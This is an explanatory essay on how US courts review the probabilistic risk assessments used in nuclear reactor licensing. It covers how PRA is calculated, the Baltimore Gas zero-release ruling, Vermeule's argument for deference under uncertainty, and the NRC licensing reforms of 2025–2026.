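# Judicial Review of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Nuclear Power Licensing

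## Reactor licensing, accident probabilities and court review

Nuclear regulators rely partly on estimates of how likely a rare accident is when they decide whether a reactor may run. These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which engineers list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities with the harm that would follow. When someone asks a court to review a license or rule and set it aside, the judges have to decide how closely to examine a figure such as one accident in 10,000 years of operation, which no plant will run long enough to confirm. Some judges have accepted such figures once the agency explained them. Others have insisted that the agency account for its doubts and for unlikely harms when it makes the decision. Some critics would go further and have someone outside the agency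 check the calculations.

The main setting is the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has up to five members appointed by the president, has licensed reactors since 1975. In 1954, Congress told the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both to stimulate a private nuclear industry and to regulate it (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006, *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement*). These two jobs were hard to reconcile, and the 1975 reorganization gave the NRC only the job of regulating.

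### Two statutes and two duties

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to find, before it licenses a plant, that the plant will provide adequate protection to public health and safety. The Act does not define that standard numerically, and courts have never read it to mean zero risk. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets the level of adequate protection, but may do so when deciding whether to require more than that.

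The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires a federal agency to study and disclose the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, usually in an environmental impact statement or a shorter environmental assessment. Judges expect the agency to take a "hard look" at these effects, but NEPA does not forbid any outcome, so the agency may go ahead despite the harm it finds. Even if a plant passes the safety test, an objector can therefore challenge its license on the ground that the study of severe accidents was inadequate.

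The AEC at first treated its new environmental duty as a side matter, and in 1971 the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of its rules for that reason in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC*. According to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the AEC then wrote specific environmental findings into its hearing rules, where they remained in substance for more than fifty years.

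### From a hearing to a court

Objections to a reactor license application begin within the NRC. Once the agency accepts an application, it announces an opportunity for a hearing, and a neighbor, state or advocacy group with a concrete stake may ask to take part. The request must contain at least one "contention", a specific dispute with the application supported by facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, normally one lawyer and two technical members, decides which contentions to admit and takes evidence on those. The losing side can ask the Commission to review the board's decision.

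A party can seek court review only after losing before the Commission, by petitioning a federal court of appeals, generally within 60 days. The Supreme Court held in 2025, in *NRC v. Texas*, that an objector who never became a party to the licensing proceeding cannot challenge the license in court. The judges hear no testimony and read the record that the agency compiled, so they will rarely see an expert's criticism that was not presented to the agency.

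Courts review NRC decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court gave the test its usual form in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a case about car safety belts. An agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. A court reviewing a PRA therefore asks whether the NRC showed how it reached a figure such as 1 in 10,000 and dealt with the serious objections to it, rather than whether the figure is right. Courts defer most to an agency's scientific predictions, meaning that they accept reasonable judgments they might not have made themselves. This principle goes back to the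 Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *Baltimore Gas*. When the agency does lose, the court usually sends the matter back for a better explanation rather than substituting its own figure.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Older reactor regulation, which engineers call deterministic, starts from a fixed list of "design-basis" accidents. The applicant must show, on cautious assumptions, that the plant would survive each one, and nobody has to calculate how often they would happen. PRA studies also cover severe accidents, in which several things fail at once and the core suffers major damage. These accidents lie beyond the design-basis list, and the NRC's 2025 history, *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the safety reports for individual plants do not typically cover them.

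Analysts begin with initiating events, such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches at every system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. To estimate the probability of a branch, they draw a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the combinations of broken valves, dead batteries and human errors that could cause it. The probabilities of these basic failures come from failure records. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The Inspector General's office gave the example of 100 reactors running for 10 years, or 1,000 reactor-years. At a core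 damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, one accident would be expected in that time.

Many assessments stop there, at what the NRC calls level one, the level regulators use most. At level two, analysts estimate how often the containment building would fail and how much radioactive material would escape. At level three, they follow the material downwind and estimate doses, deaths and economic loss. The NRC most often calculates risk as probability multiplied by consequence.

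A small invented example shows how much can hang on one assumption. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 20, and if both fail the core overheats. If the failures are independent, core damage by this route has a frequency of

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/40,000 a year.

Now suppose that both generators draw on one fuel tank, and that water in the fuel sometimes stops the pair of them. Each still fails 1 time in 20, but both fail together 1 time in 100. The frequency becomes

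1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year,

which is four times as high. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is easy to miss. A log that tracked each generator separately would look the same in both cases, because neither machine has become less reliable. What has changed is that once one of them fails, the other fails 1 time in 5 instead of 1 time in 20.

In the second case, if the containment fails in 1 such accident out of 10, a large release happens once in 100,000 years. If the release would kill 200 people, the risk is 0.002 deaths a year. By this calculation, an accident that killed two people once in 1,000 years would carry the same risk, though many people living near the plant would not consider the two equal.

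The probability estimates are also very uncertain. In a 1984 reference document that the Inspector General's office summarized, the NRC found the data good for frequent events and poor for rare ones, because very reliable equipment fails too seldom to produce much data. Estimates of severe core damage were usually around once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the NRC acknowledged that nobody could check them directly. It put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten for accidents that begin inside the plant, not counting doubts about the models. For earthquakes, fires and floods, the true figure might be 10 to 30 times higher or lower than the estimate. With a factor of 30, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true figure anywhere from about 1 in 330 to 1 in 300,000.

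A PRA is more reliable when engineers use it to rank weaknesses within one plant. At the Surry plant in Virginia, an analysis of earthquakes traced most of the core damage risk to two kinds of accident sequence, loss of outside power and leaks through pump seals. The operator can use that result to decide which equipment to look at first, and it can remain useful even if the estimate of total risk is off by a factor of ten.

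### How PRA entered regulation

In 1957 the AEC published its first estimate of the damage a severe reactor accident might cause. Experts agreed that the chance of such an accident was exceedingly low, but the study gave no calculated probability because nobody then knew how to calculate one. The study helped persuade Congress to cap the industry's liability that same year.

A scandal over emergency cooling created pressure for a numerical estimate of reactor risk. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that the systems meant to flood an overheating core might not work as designed. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and Congress, but the attempt became known. Senator John Pastore asked the AEC for a quantitative, probabilistic assessment of reactor safety, and in 1972 a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began one. The NRC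 published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, the first PRA of nuclear power plants. The study found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk of core damage than the large pipe breaks on which designers had concentrated.

The executive summary of WASH-1400 compared nuclear risk with more familiar dangers, and this drew the most criticism. After Representative Morris Udall asked for a review, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group praised the method and thought the study had made work on reactor safety more rational and identified many of the important accident sequences. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study badly understated the margins of error. It blamed thin data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause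 failures. It also found that the summary misrepresented the full report. In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings, declined to endorse the summary, and told its staff not to use the study's results uncritically.

Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident followed the kind of sequence that WASH-1400 had identified as a leading contributor to core damage. Two official inquiries, one for the president and one for the NRC, recommended more work on accident probabilities, and the NRC's inquiry criticized the agency for being slow to use the techniques it already had. The accident helped show which sequences to worry about, and the method gained standing from it. But the Lewis group's doubts about the method's numbers still held, because a single event could settle very little about how often such sequences occur.

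In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed one-tenth of 1 percent of the risk of accidental death from all other causes. The ordinary accident risk was then roughly 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. A parallel goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to one-tenth of 1 percent of the risk from all other causes. The goals are policy, and a plant's license does not depend on meeting them. The NRC later adopted a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a working benchmark. In the hypothetical plant above, a single accident sequence would reach that benchmark if the generators share a weakness, and a quarter of it if they do not.

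In a 1995 policy statement that still sets the framework for PRA's use, the NRC committed to using PRA more widely, as far as the data and methods allow, as a complement to deterministic rules and defense in depth. Defense in depth is the practice of layering barriers so that safety never depends on just one. A PRA figure is therefore seldom the only support for a license challenged in court, which makes it harder for an objector to overturn the license by discrediting the figure alone.

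### Findings for one plant and findings for all

When a question comes up in every licensing case, the NRC may answer it once, by rule, and apply the answer to all of them. Such a generic determination saves boards from hearing the same evidence repeatedly. However, under the NRC's procedural rules, a party cannot challenge a regulation in a hearing on a single plant unless the agency grants a waiver for special circumstances. An objector who disputes a generic finding must instead comment while the NRC is writing the rule and then challenge the rule in court.

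Accident probabilities do not always suit generic treatment. The same 1984 reference document noted that features of a plant's design or operation can strongly affect which accident sequences dominate, which makes it hard to validate a result for plants in general. In 1988 the NRC therefore asked every operator to search its own plant for weaknesses that a general study would miss. When the agency updated WASH-1400 in 1990, it analyzed five plants separately and estimated the chance of a core melt at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. The agency has nonetheless continued to extend its generic environmental findings, and in April 2026 it added a set for new reactors to its regulations.

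### Licensing in late 2026

That rule is part of a larger rewriting of the licensing system. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 set deadlines for certain applications that reuse an approved design at or beside an existing reactor site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews of these applications in 18 months, its hearings in two years and the whole decision in 25 months. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with at most 18 months to decide on any new reactor and one year to decide whether to keep an existing one running. It also directed the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

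Hearings have changed most. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on every construction permit even if nobody objects, and the Commission used to hold it after its staff's review, as a check on that review. The rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May 15, and an accompanying policy statement turned this hearing into a public meeting about 30 days after the NRC accepts an application, with up to five minutes for each speaker. The rule also removed the environmental findings that went back to *Calvert Cliffs*, on the ground that no statute requires them.

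Contested hearings are still the route to court, but they will run on a much tighter schedule. The NRC announced the final rule on October 30 in a release carried by Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The agency aims to complete most cases in about a year. Hearings will begin soon after a board admits a contention, whereas previously they generally began after the staff finished its technical review. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication and applies to hearing opportunities that open after that. It does not change the standards for getting a license.

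The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal behind that rule, would require objectors to argue more of the merits in their first filing. Anyone disputing a PRA would then need to have an expert critique of its accident estimate ready before the agency's own engineers had finished examining that estimate. The NRC answered that the schedule leaves room for a second round of contentions and that its past experience showed the deadlines to be reasonable. It also proposed to keep licensing boards as the usual judges, citing their independence and technical expertise.

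The NRC is also narrowing review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established to advise on reactor hazards. In the 1960s, the committee pressed the AEC to study core meltdowns. Newsroom America reported in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that, under a rule the NRC announced in November, the committee's reviews will concentrate on novel designs and issues important to safety.

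PRA may soon play a larger role in licensing. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its reactor rules, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the Commission aimed to take up a final version around the end of the year. One provision, described in Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, would let operators change a plant without prior approval if they used core damage frequency and similar measures to show that the change raised the likelihood or consequences of an accident no more than minimally. Because a hearing normally requires a license amendment, more plant changes based on these calculations would take effect without review by a board or court.

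A companion proposal would cut back environmental review. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026) explained in *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* that the NRC would generally limit its environmental studies, and therefore the environmental contentions it admits, to radiological effects. Accidents and waste would still qualify as radiological. But the proposal would also exclude effects that are remote in time or place or that result from a long causal chain. An objector who fears a leak from buried waste centuries from now, or an accident that takes five successive failures, would have to overcome that exclusion. The NRC relied partly on Congress's 2023 amendments to NEPA and partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The NRC scheduled the final rule for publication on November 23, 2026, and Kriha and colleagues, who advise the industry, expected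 legal challenges if the agency kept the text as proposed.

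## The case for deferring to the agency: the zero-release ruling

The best-known ruling that left a risk estimate to the agency concerned nuclear waste. Some reactor waste stays toxic for about 250,000 years. From 1974, the agency licensed plants on the assumption that none of the most dangerous waste would escape once sealed in a permanent repository, though no such repository existed. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, fought this zero-release assumption for most of a decade. It won twice in the D.C. Circuit and lost twice in the Supreme Court, the second time 8–0 in June 1983.

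### What Table S-3 listed

The dispute began with one plant, Vermont Yankee. NRDC wanted the AEC to consider the plant's solid waste before granting an operating license, but a licensing board answered that waste disposal had no place in a decision about one reactor. The challenge still led the AEC to open a rulemaking in 1972 on how the whole fuel cycle, from the uranium mine to the disposal site, should count in licensing (Wamsley, 1983, *Return to Vermont Yankee and the Foreclosure of Judicial Review*).

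Nobody could say which mine would supply a given reactor or where its waste would end up, so the staff described typical facilities and assigned each reactor a share of their effects. One was a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. Glaser, Buck and Briggs, who reviewed these models for the NRC, write in *Conclusions and Recommendations of the Hearing Board* (1978) that the staff assumed the plant would serve 57 reactors and therefore assigned each reactor one fifty-seventh of its yearly effects.

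Table S-3 listed the resulting estimates of the land, water and fossil fuel that the fuel cycle would use, and the chemicals and radioactivity it would release, for one year's operation of a typical reactor cooled by ordinary water. Every environmental impact statement for a new plant had to rely on the table, and a licensing board could not reopen its values. When a board weighed a plant's costs against its benefits, it took the fuel cycle's share of the costs from the table.

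The largest radioactive entry in the final version, by far, was 11 million curies of high-level and transuranic waste per plant per year. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second, and transuranic elements are those heavier than uranium, such as plutonium.) The table recorded this waste as buried in a federal repository, with no release afterward. Licensing boards therefore counted no long-term environmental harm from the most dangerous material a reactor produced.

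### From the original rule to the final one

The original 1974 table had no number for the long-term effects of this waste because the staff believed that someone would develop the technology to isolate it. The evidence was thin, and the main account of disposal methods was a 20-page statement by Frank Pittman, an AEC official. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit upheld the table's treatment of mining and fuel production but threw out the part on reprocessing and waste. The court criticized Pittman's statement as conclusory and objected that nobody had been able to probe it at the hearing. The NRC, which had by then replaced the AEC, stopped issuing construction permits and full-power licenses until November of that year and told its staff to prepare a better study.

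The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). Writing for the Court, Justice William Rehnquist read the 1976 ruling as an attempt to make the agency hold a fuller hearing than the law required. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency writing an ordinary rule to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result. The agency may add cross-examination or other features of a trial, but judges generally may not require them, however technical or important the subject. The Court did not decide whether the evidence supported a zero for buried waste. It sent that question back to the D.C. Circuit, which considered it along with NRDC's challenges to the newer versions of the table.

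The NRC had issued an interim version in March 1977, based on the new staff study. This version stated outright that the waste would remain buried and have no effect on the environment. The agency conceded gaps in its information but judged that the drawbacks of waiting outweighed those of going ahead. After further hearings, it adopted the final version, which took effect in September 1979. According to the NRC, this differed only slightly from the interim version. The final rule also made clear that boards must consider the health effects of the listed releases.

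The three tables had much the same numbers, but the evidence behind them grew. By 1983 it included two staff studies, thousands of pages of comments and more than two weeks of hearings. Much of this work followed the 1976 decision that the Supreme Court reversed. The agency had been willing to license reactors on the basis of Pittman's 20 pages, and it ordered a new study of waste only after a court had rejected those pages.

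### Why the NRC entered zero

The final rule assumed that the waste would go into a bed of salt several hundred meters underground. Salt deforms slowly under pressure, so some kinds of crack would tend to heal. The main danger was that water might enter through a geologic fault, a meteorite crater or a shaft someone dug, then dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface.

At the 1983 Supreme Court argument in *Baltimore Gas*, the government's lawyer, David Strauss, gave the NRC's estimates for the rarest of these events. A meteorite a mile and a quarter across would strike a repository about once in 10 trillion years, and an earthquake fault would cut through a typical site about once in 25 billion years. Over the 250,000 years for which the waste stays toxic, the chances are about 1 in 40 million for the meteorite and 1 in 100,000 for the fault. Groundwater was more likely to get in, but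 it moves so slowly that, by the NRC's calculations, the radioactivity would have weakened greatly by the time it reached the surface. The most exposed person would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation.

All of these estimates were based on the assumption that the country would find a good site and build a working repository. The NRC had no site, and it called the evidence that one would be found "tentative but favorable". It concluded that "the probabilities favor" effective isolation and told licensing boards to assume it. It declined to show its doubts in the table or let boards weigh them, because each board would then repeat an argument unrelated to the plant before it.

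The agency also argued that the table was cautious overall, since it counted all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel as escaping while the repository was still open, a period of six to 20 years. Glaser and colleagues found further overstatements in the reprocessing model. The staff had assumed that a plant would process fuel 160 days after it left the reactor, but in practice the wait would be five years or more, which would cut the fuel's radioactivity to about an eighth. The staff had also overestimated how much fuel each reactor would discharge and how heavily it would use that fuel, which raised the estimated releases by another fifth.

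In April 1982 the D.C. Circuit struck down all three versions, by two votes to one, because they kept acknowledged uncertainties from affecting any license. In *Discussion of NRDC v. NRC, D.C. Cir. No. 74-1586 and Consolidated Cases*, the NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1982), counted 33 operating licenses and 57 construction permits that relied directly on the table. He advised an appeal, but told the commissioners that their case would be stronger if they could find that safe disposal was highly likely rather than merely the outcome that the probabilities favored. Read literally, the latter phrase covers a 51 percent chance of success as well as a 99 percent chance.

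### How the Court reached its result

O'Connor (1983) wrote for all eight justices who took part in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*. She began by leaving the question of whether the country should rely on nuclear power to Congress, the states and the public. The courts only had to decide whether the NRC had followed NEPA and whether its decision was arbitrary or capricious.

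The justices then noted that NRDC had not challenged the NRC's judgment that the probabilities favored zero release, and that the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it. They also noted that nobody claimed the uncertainties were trivial, or that the harm would be small if the assumption proved badly wrong. They therefore did not have to decide how likely successful disposal must be before an agency may treat it as certain, and they did not test the weakness that Bickwit had identified.

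O'Connor found that the NRC had met NEPA's disclosure requirement. Its published explanation of the rule described how water might get into a repository, and Table S-3 referred readers to staff reports with more detail. NRDC's lawyer, Timothy Atkeson, had conceded much of this at argument. When O'Connor asked him whether the NRC had considered the relevant evidence, he answered, "I think on the whole, yes, they did." Another justice pressed Strauss on why readers had to go to a different document to learn of the risks, and remarked that Strauss's own account in court was much plainer to a layman than anything in the table. The opinion nonetheless accepted disclosure by cross-reference.

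NRDC's main complaint was that disclosure had changed nothing, because the NRC had admitted its doubts and then barred every board from acting on them. O'Connor agreed in part, writing that an agency must allow all significant environmental risks to bear on its decision whether to go ahead. But NEPA does not dictate where in the agency that must happen. Any reactor of a given size adds about the same waste to a common repository, so the Commission could consider the risks once, by rule, and bind its boards to the answer. Strauss had told the justices that the Commission would stop licensing reactors altogether if it ever found the risks unacceptable.

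The remaining question was whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily in deciding that the uncertainty was too small to affect any license. O'Connor first noted that the table containing the zero was meant only to help boards weigh the costs and benefits of individual reactors. The NRC had not used it to choose a disposal method or a site. Other proceedings would deal with those questions, and one of them, the waste confidence proceeding, would consider whether safe disposal would be available at all.

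She also refused to judge the zero apart from the rest of the table. The NRC may have understated what would leak after the waste was sealed, but it had overstated what would escape before then, and she thought it reasonable to set one against the other. Suppose the table lists 100 units of early release when the true amount is 40, and lists no later release. The total is still cautious if the sealed waste leaks less than 60 units, but the table badly understates the harm if it leaks 500.

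The offset therefore works only if the later leak is limited. The NRC's staff had traced the flow of contaminated water from a failed repository and judged the consequences insignificant, and the Court relied on that work. But the two kinds of release are hard to add together, so overestimating the gas release is little help in judging whether underestimating the later leak matters. The largest gaseous entry in the table was about 400,000 curies of krypton-85, less than 4 percent of the curies in the buried waste. Krypton is a chemically inert gas that loses half its radioactivity in about 11 years. Plutonium can lodge in human bone, and its most common form in spent fuel takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.

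Finally, O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". A court reviewing that kind of scientific determination, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, "must generally be at its most deferential". The staff had admitted that nobody could rigorously verify the long-term risks, and the Court treated this as a reason to defer more to the agency.

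O'Connor also drew support from two commissioners who had doubts. Peter Bradford was unhappy with the zero but called it a responsible working assumption for NEPA purposes, and he accepted it because it did not seem to make the table as a whole less cautious. Victor Gilinsky, who was harsher, thought the Commission should ask openly whether to license any reactors, given the waste problem, instead of concealing its approval in a table of numbers. But he also thought it "naive" to suppose that fuel-cycle releases could change the licensing decision for one plant and not another.

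Gilinsky's last point is stronger than it may look, because a cost that is the same for every plant can still turn a small net benefit into a net loss, even though it cannot make one plant better than another. If the waste risk counts as 5 units of cost, it makes no difference to the decision on a plant whose benefits exceed its other costs by 100, but it rules out a plant whose margin is 3. Atkeson made a similar argument when he asked the Court to consider a "marginal plant". The NRC's conclusion that the uncertainty could not affect any license was therefore a claim that the risk was smaller than the margin of every plant it might approve. Neither the rule nor the opinion gave a figure for the risk or the margins.

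The Court concluded that the NRC had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected its findings to its choice. It also rejected a complaint that the earlier tables had kept boards from considering health effects, because NRDC could not point to a case in which a board had refused such evidence.

### What the Court held and what later courts cite

The Court held only that an agency could use zero for one entry in a generally cautious table when deciding whether to license individual reactors, where the agency had disclosed its uncertainties and nobody disputed its underlying prediction. The Court did not find that buried waste would never leak, or hold that an agency may ignore a serious risk after mentioning it.

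Later courts mostly cite *Baltimore Gas* for its sentence about the frontiers of science. They have quoted it in litigation over a national forest in California and over permits from the Army Corps of Engineers. They often omit the word "generally", and usually the facts that made deference easy in 1983. A court that defers to a disputed accident probability, with no offsetting caution elsewhere in the analysis, goes further than O'Connor did.

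Commentators immediately disagreed about how much the decision allowed. McChesney (1983), in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, pointed out that the two courts agreed that NEPA requires an agency to disclose and consider uncertainty, but differed over whether the NRC had done so. McChesney worried that agencies could now address very large uncertainties only briefly, but found it hard to fault the Court because NEPA has no standard for how much weight an uncertainty deserves.

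Wamsley's fear that little was left of judicial review was exaggerated. The 1978 decision had stopped judges from demanding better procedures, and the 1983 decision, *Baltimore Gas*, made it difficult to attack the substance of a generic rule. But eighteen days later, the Supreme Court set aside an agency's decision on car safety belts in *State Farm* because the agency had not explained it adequately. In 2012, the D.C. Circuit also rejected a later NRC finding about waste. *Baltimore Gas* gives an agency latitude over a prediction only if the agency has explained it.

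### The wider argument for deference

Courts deferred to nuclear regulators well before NEPA existed. In 1956 the AEC let the Power Reactor Development Company start building an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The agency's own advisory committee had said it lacked the information to be confident that the plant could run there without endangering the public. Labor unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the AEC in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). The Court held that the agency could allow construction on a preliminary safety finding and leave the definitive one until the company asked to operate the plant. The majority gave weight to the AEC's settled reading of its statute, which Congress had known about and left in place.

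The 1961 case supports the sensible idea that an agency may act on incomplete knowledge if it has to decide again when it knows more. O'Connor relied on a similar idea when she pointed to the NRC's other proceedings on waste. But the AEC could have refused to let Fermi 1 run, in which case the company would have lost its money and the public would have faced no radiation, whereas the reactors would already have produced the waste by the time anyone could test a repository.

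Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, defended *Vermont Yankee* in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1978 by asking what would replace a nuclear plant that courts delayed. The likely replacement at the time was coal, which kills people through mining accidents and air pollution. If judges scrutinize nuclear risks closely while coal plants are built more easily, more people may die, even if each ruling looks cautious on its own. Breyer thought Congress and the agencies should compare energy sources, because a court reviewing a single nuclear license is poorly equipped to do so.

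This argument is a good answer to the view that strict review is automatically the safe course, because refusing or delaying a license carries its own risks. But it does not show that a particular risk estimate is sound. An agency needs reasonable risk estimates for both nuclear power and coal to compare them, and understating the nuclear risk would distort the comparison that Breyer wanted agencies to make. The argument also depends on what would replace the plant, which varies by place and decade.

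The law professor Adrian Vermeule offers the most developed theory of deference in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). It concerns what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability. Vermeule distinguishes an agency's reasons for choosing one option over another from its reasons for choosing at all. Under Knightian uncertainty, an agency may have no reasons of the first kind but excellent reasons of the second. In that case, a court that keeps asking why the agency chose this option is asking for a reason that does not exist.

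Vermeule's clearest example is the Interior Department's decision on whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard of the Sonoran Desert as a threatened species. Scientists had discredited the old method of estimating its population, counting droppings, and the new method was not yet reliable. The department found that the lizards were persisting, and a federal appeals court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. But the opposite finding would have had no more evidence. Vermeule takes this symmetry as a sign that the department had no reason to prefer one finding over the other, so a court that could strike down either on the same ground should accept the agency's.

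The theory also covers how cautious to be. One standard rule from decision theory combines the extremes:

estimated harm = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case,

where α runs from 0 for complete optimism to 1 for complete pessimism. If the worst case is 1,000 deaths and the best is none, an α of 0.1 gives an estimate of 100 deaths and an α of 1 gives 1,000. The zero-release assumption, taken alone, corresponds to an α of 0. Nothing in the theory of rational choice fixes the right value, so a judge who demands worst-case assumptions is only replacing the agency's preference with another. Legislators may set the value by statute, as they sometimes do. In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) add that the Supreme Court has consistently overturned judges who tried to impose such a demand on their own authority.

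Vermeule would still have a court make an agency settle the question if it could do so cheaply but has not. He thinks an appeals court was right to do this when the National Park Service allowed more cruise ships into Glacier Bay in Alaska without carrying out inexpensive studies of the effects. When the question can't be settled cheaply, the agency also has to guess how much further research would be worth, and he would have courts defer to that guess too.

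Vermeule treats *Baltimore Gas* as the model of proper judicial behavior, though he describes the waste as stored at the plants, when the disputed assumption concerned a sealed repository. The case only partly fits the theory, because the NRC never claimed that probabilities were unavailable. It gave probabilities for a meteorite strike and a fault, and said that the probabilities favored success. Its figures for geologic events look like ordinary risk estimates, which a critic can check against evidence. True uncertainty better describes whether the country would find a site and build the repository, because that depended on politics as much as on geology.

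An agency that faces true uncertainty can also publish a range instead of a single number, or state the best and worst cases and explain how much weight it gives to each. The NRC considered showing the uncertainty in Table S-3 and refused. Strauss defended the refusal by arguing that each licensing board would have to balance an uncertainty nobody could quantify against the local need for power, which would produce scattered decisions that no outsider could follow. A single public decision by the Commission, Strauss argued, was easier to see and criticize. This is a good argument against asking each board to judge the waste problem afresh, but a weaker one against printing a range in the table, since the Commission could have told boards how to use it.

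The case for deference is strongest where the agency has gathered what evidence it reasonably can and a court could only replace the agency's guess with its own. Judges have less reason to defer on claims that can be tested, such as an equipment failure rate or the likelihood that two pumps fail together.

### An agency with a stake in the answer

Much of this argument assumes that the agency is trying to get the answer right. An agency that wants reactors built has a reason to choose the optimistic end of every range, and a court that accepts any choice within the range will not notice. The AEC had such a reason because the law required it to promote nuclear power. The NRC has no such duty, but Executive Order 14300 pushed it toward weighing the benefits of nuclear power, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

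The unions raised a version of this objection in 1961, arguing that the AEC would find it hard to refuse permission to operate Fermi 1 once the company had spent millions on it. The majority would not presume that the agency would neglect its duty, and noted that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, called the AEC's approach "light-hearted" and expected the money already spent to work in the applicant's favor.

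Vermeule accepts that agencies may use uncertainty as a cover for favoritism or bias. He replies that they can do the same with numbers they state confidently, so the danger doesn't justify treating uncertain decisions differently. An agency might even present a guess as a calculated risk because a calculation looks more scientific. Whether or not the agency claims certainty, courts can expose hidden motives by checking whether the findings fit the conclusion and whether the agency answered its critics. In some proceedings, the critics can also question the agency's experts. An agency that appears before the same judges year after year also has a reputation to protect.

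The reply is right that bias is not peculiar to uncertainty, but true uncertainty makes bias harder to detect. An agency that misreports a pump's failure rate contradicts its own maintenance records, but no record would contradict its choice of an α of 0 where a neutral body would have chosen 0.5. One safeguard is to check across many decisions whether the agency's optimism always benefits the applicant. Vermeule mentions inconsistency as a sign of bias but treats it, too, as a general problem with no special rule for uncertain cases. Table S-3 does fairly well in such a comparison, because the NRC was optimistic about the repository but deliberately pessimistic about gases and reprocessing.

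The methods Vermeule lists also depend on procedures that courts cannot always require. After *Vermont Yankee*, judges generally cannot order an agency to let critics question its experts during a rulemaking. If neither Congress nor the agency provides for such questioning, a court has to look for bias in a record that the agency assembled. Deference to the NRC's conclusions is easier to justify when the agency gives its critics a real chance to help build that record, and the tighter hearing deadlines it adopted in 2026 reduce that chance.

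### Deference after *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

The Supreme Court has since distinguished more sharply between interpreting a statute and reviewing an agency's predictions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may give respect to a reading the agency adopted early and has held consistently. The Court also said that review of an agency's factfinding and policy choices remains deferential.

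A court today would still defer in *Baltimore Gas*, because the dispute was about a prediction and how to use it. In *Power Reactor Development*, a court today would decide for itself whether the Atomic Energy Act allows construction before a definitive safety finding, and would treat the AEC's long-standing practice as evidence rather than as settling the matter. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court also recognized that Congress sometimes leaves a term for an agency to define, and one of its examples was a nuclear safety statute that lets the NRC define a "substantial safety hazard". Courts have good reason to treat the agency's judgment of what counts as adequate protection similarly.

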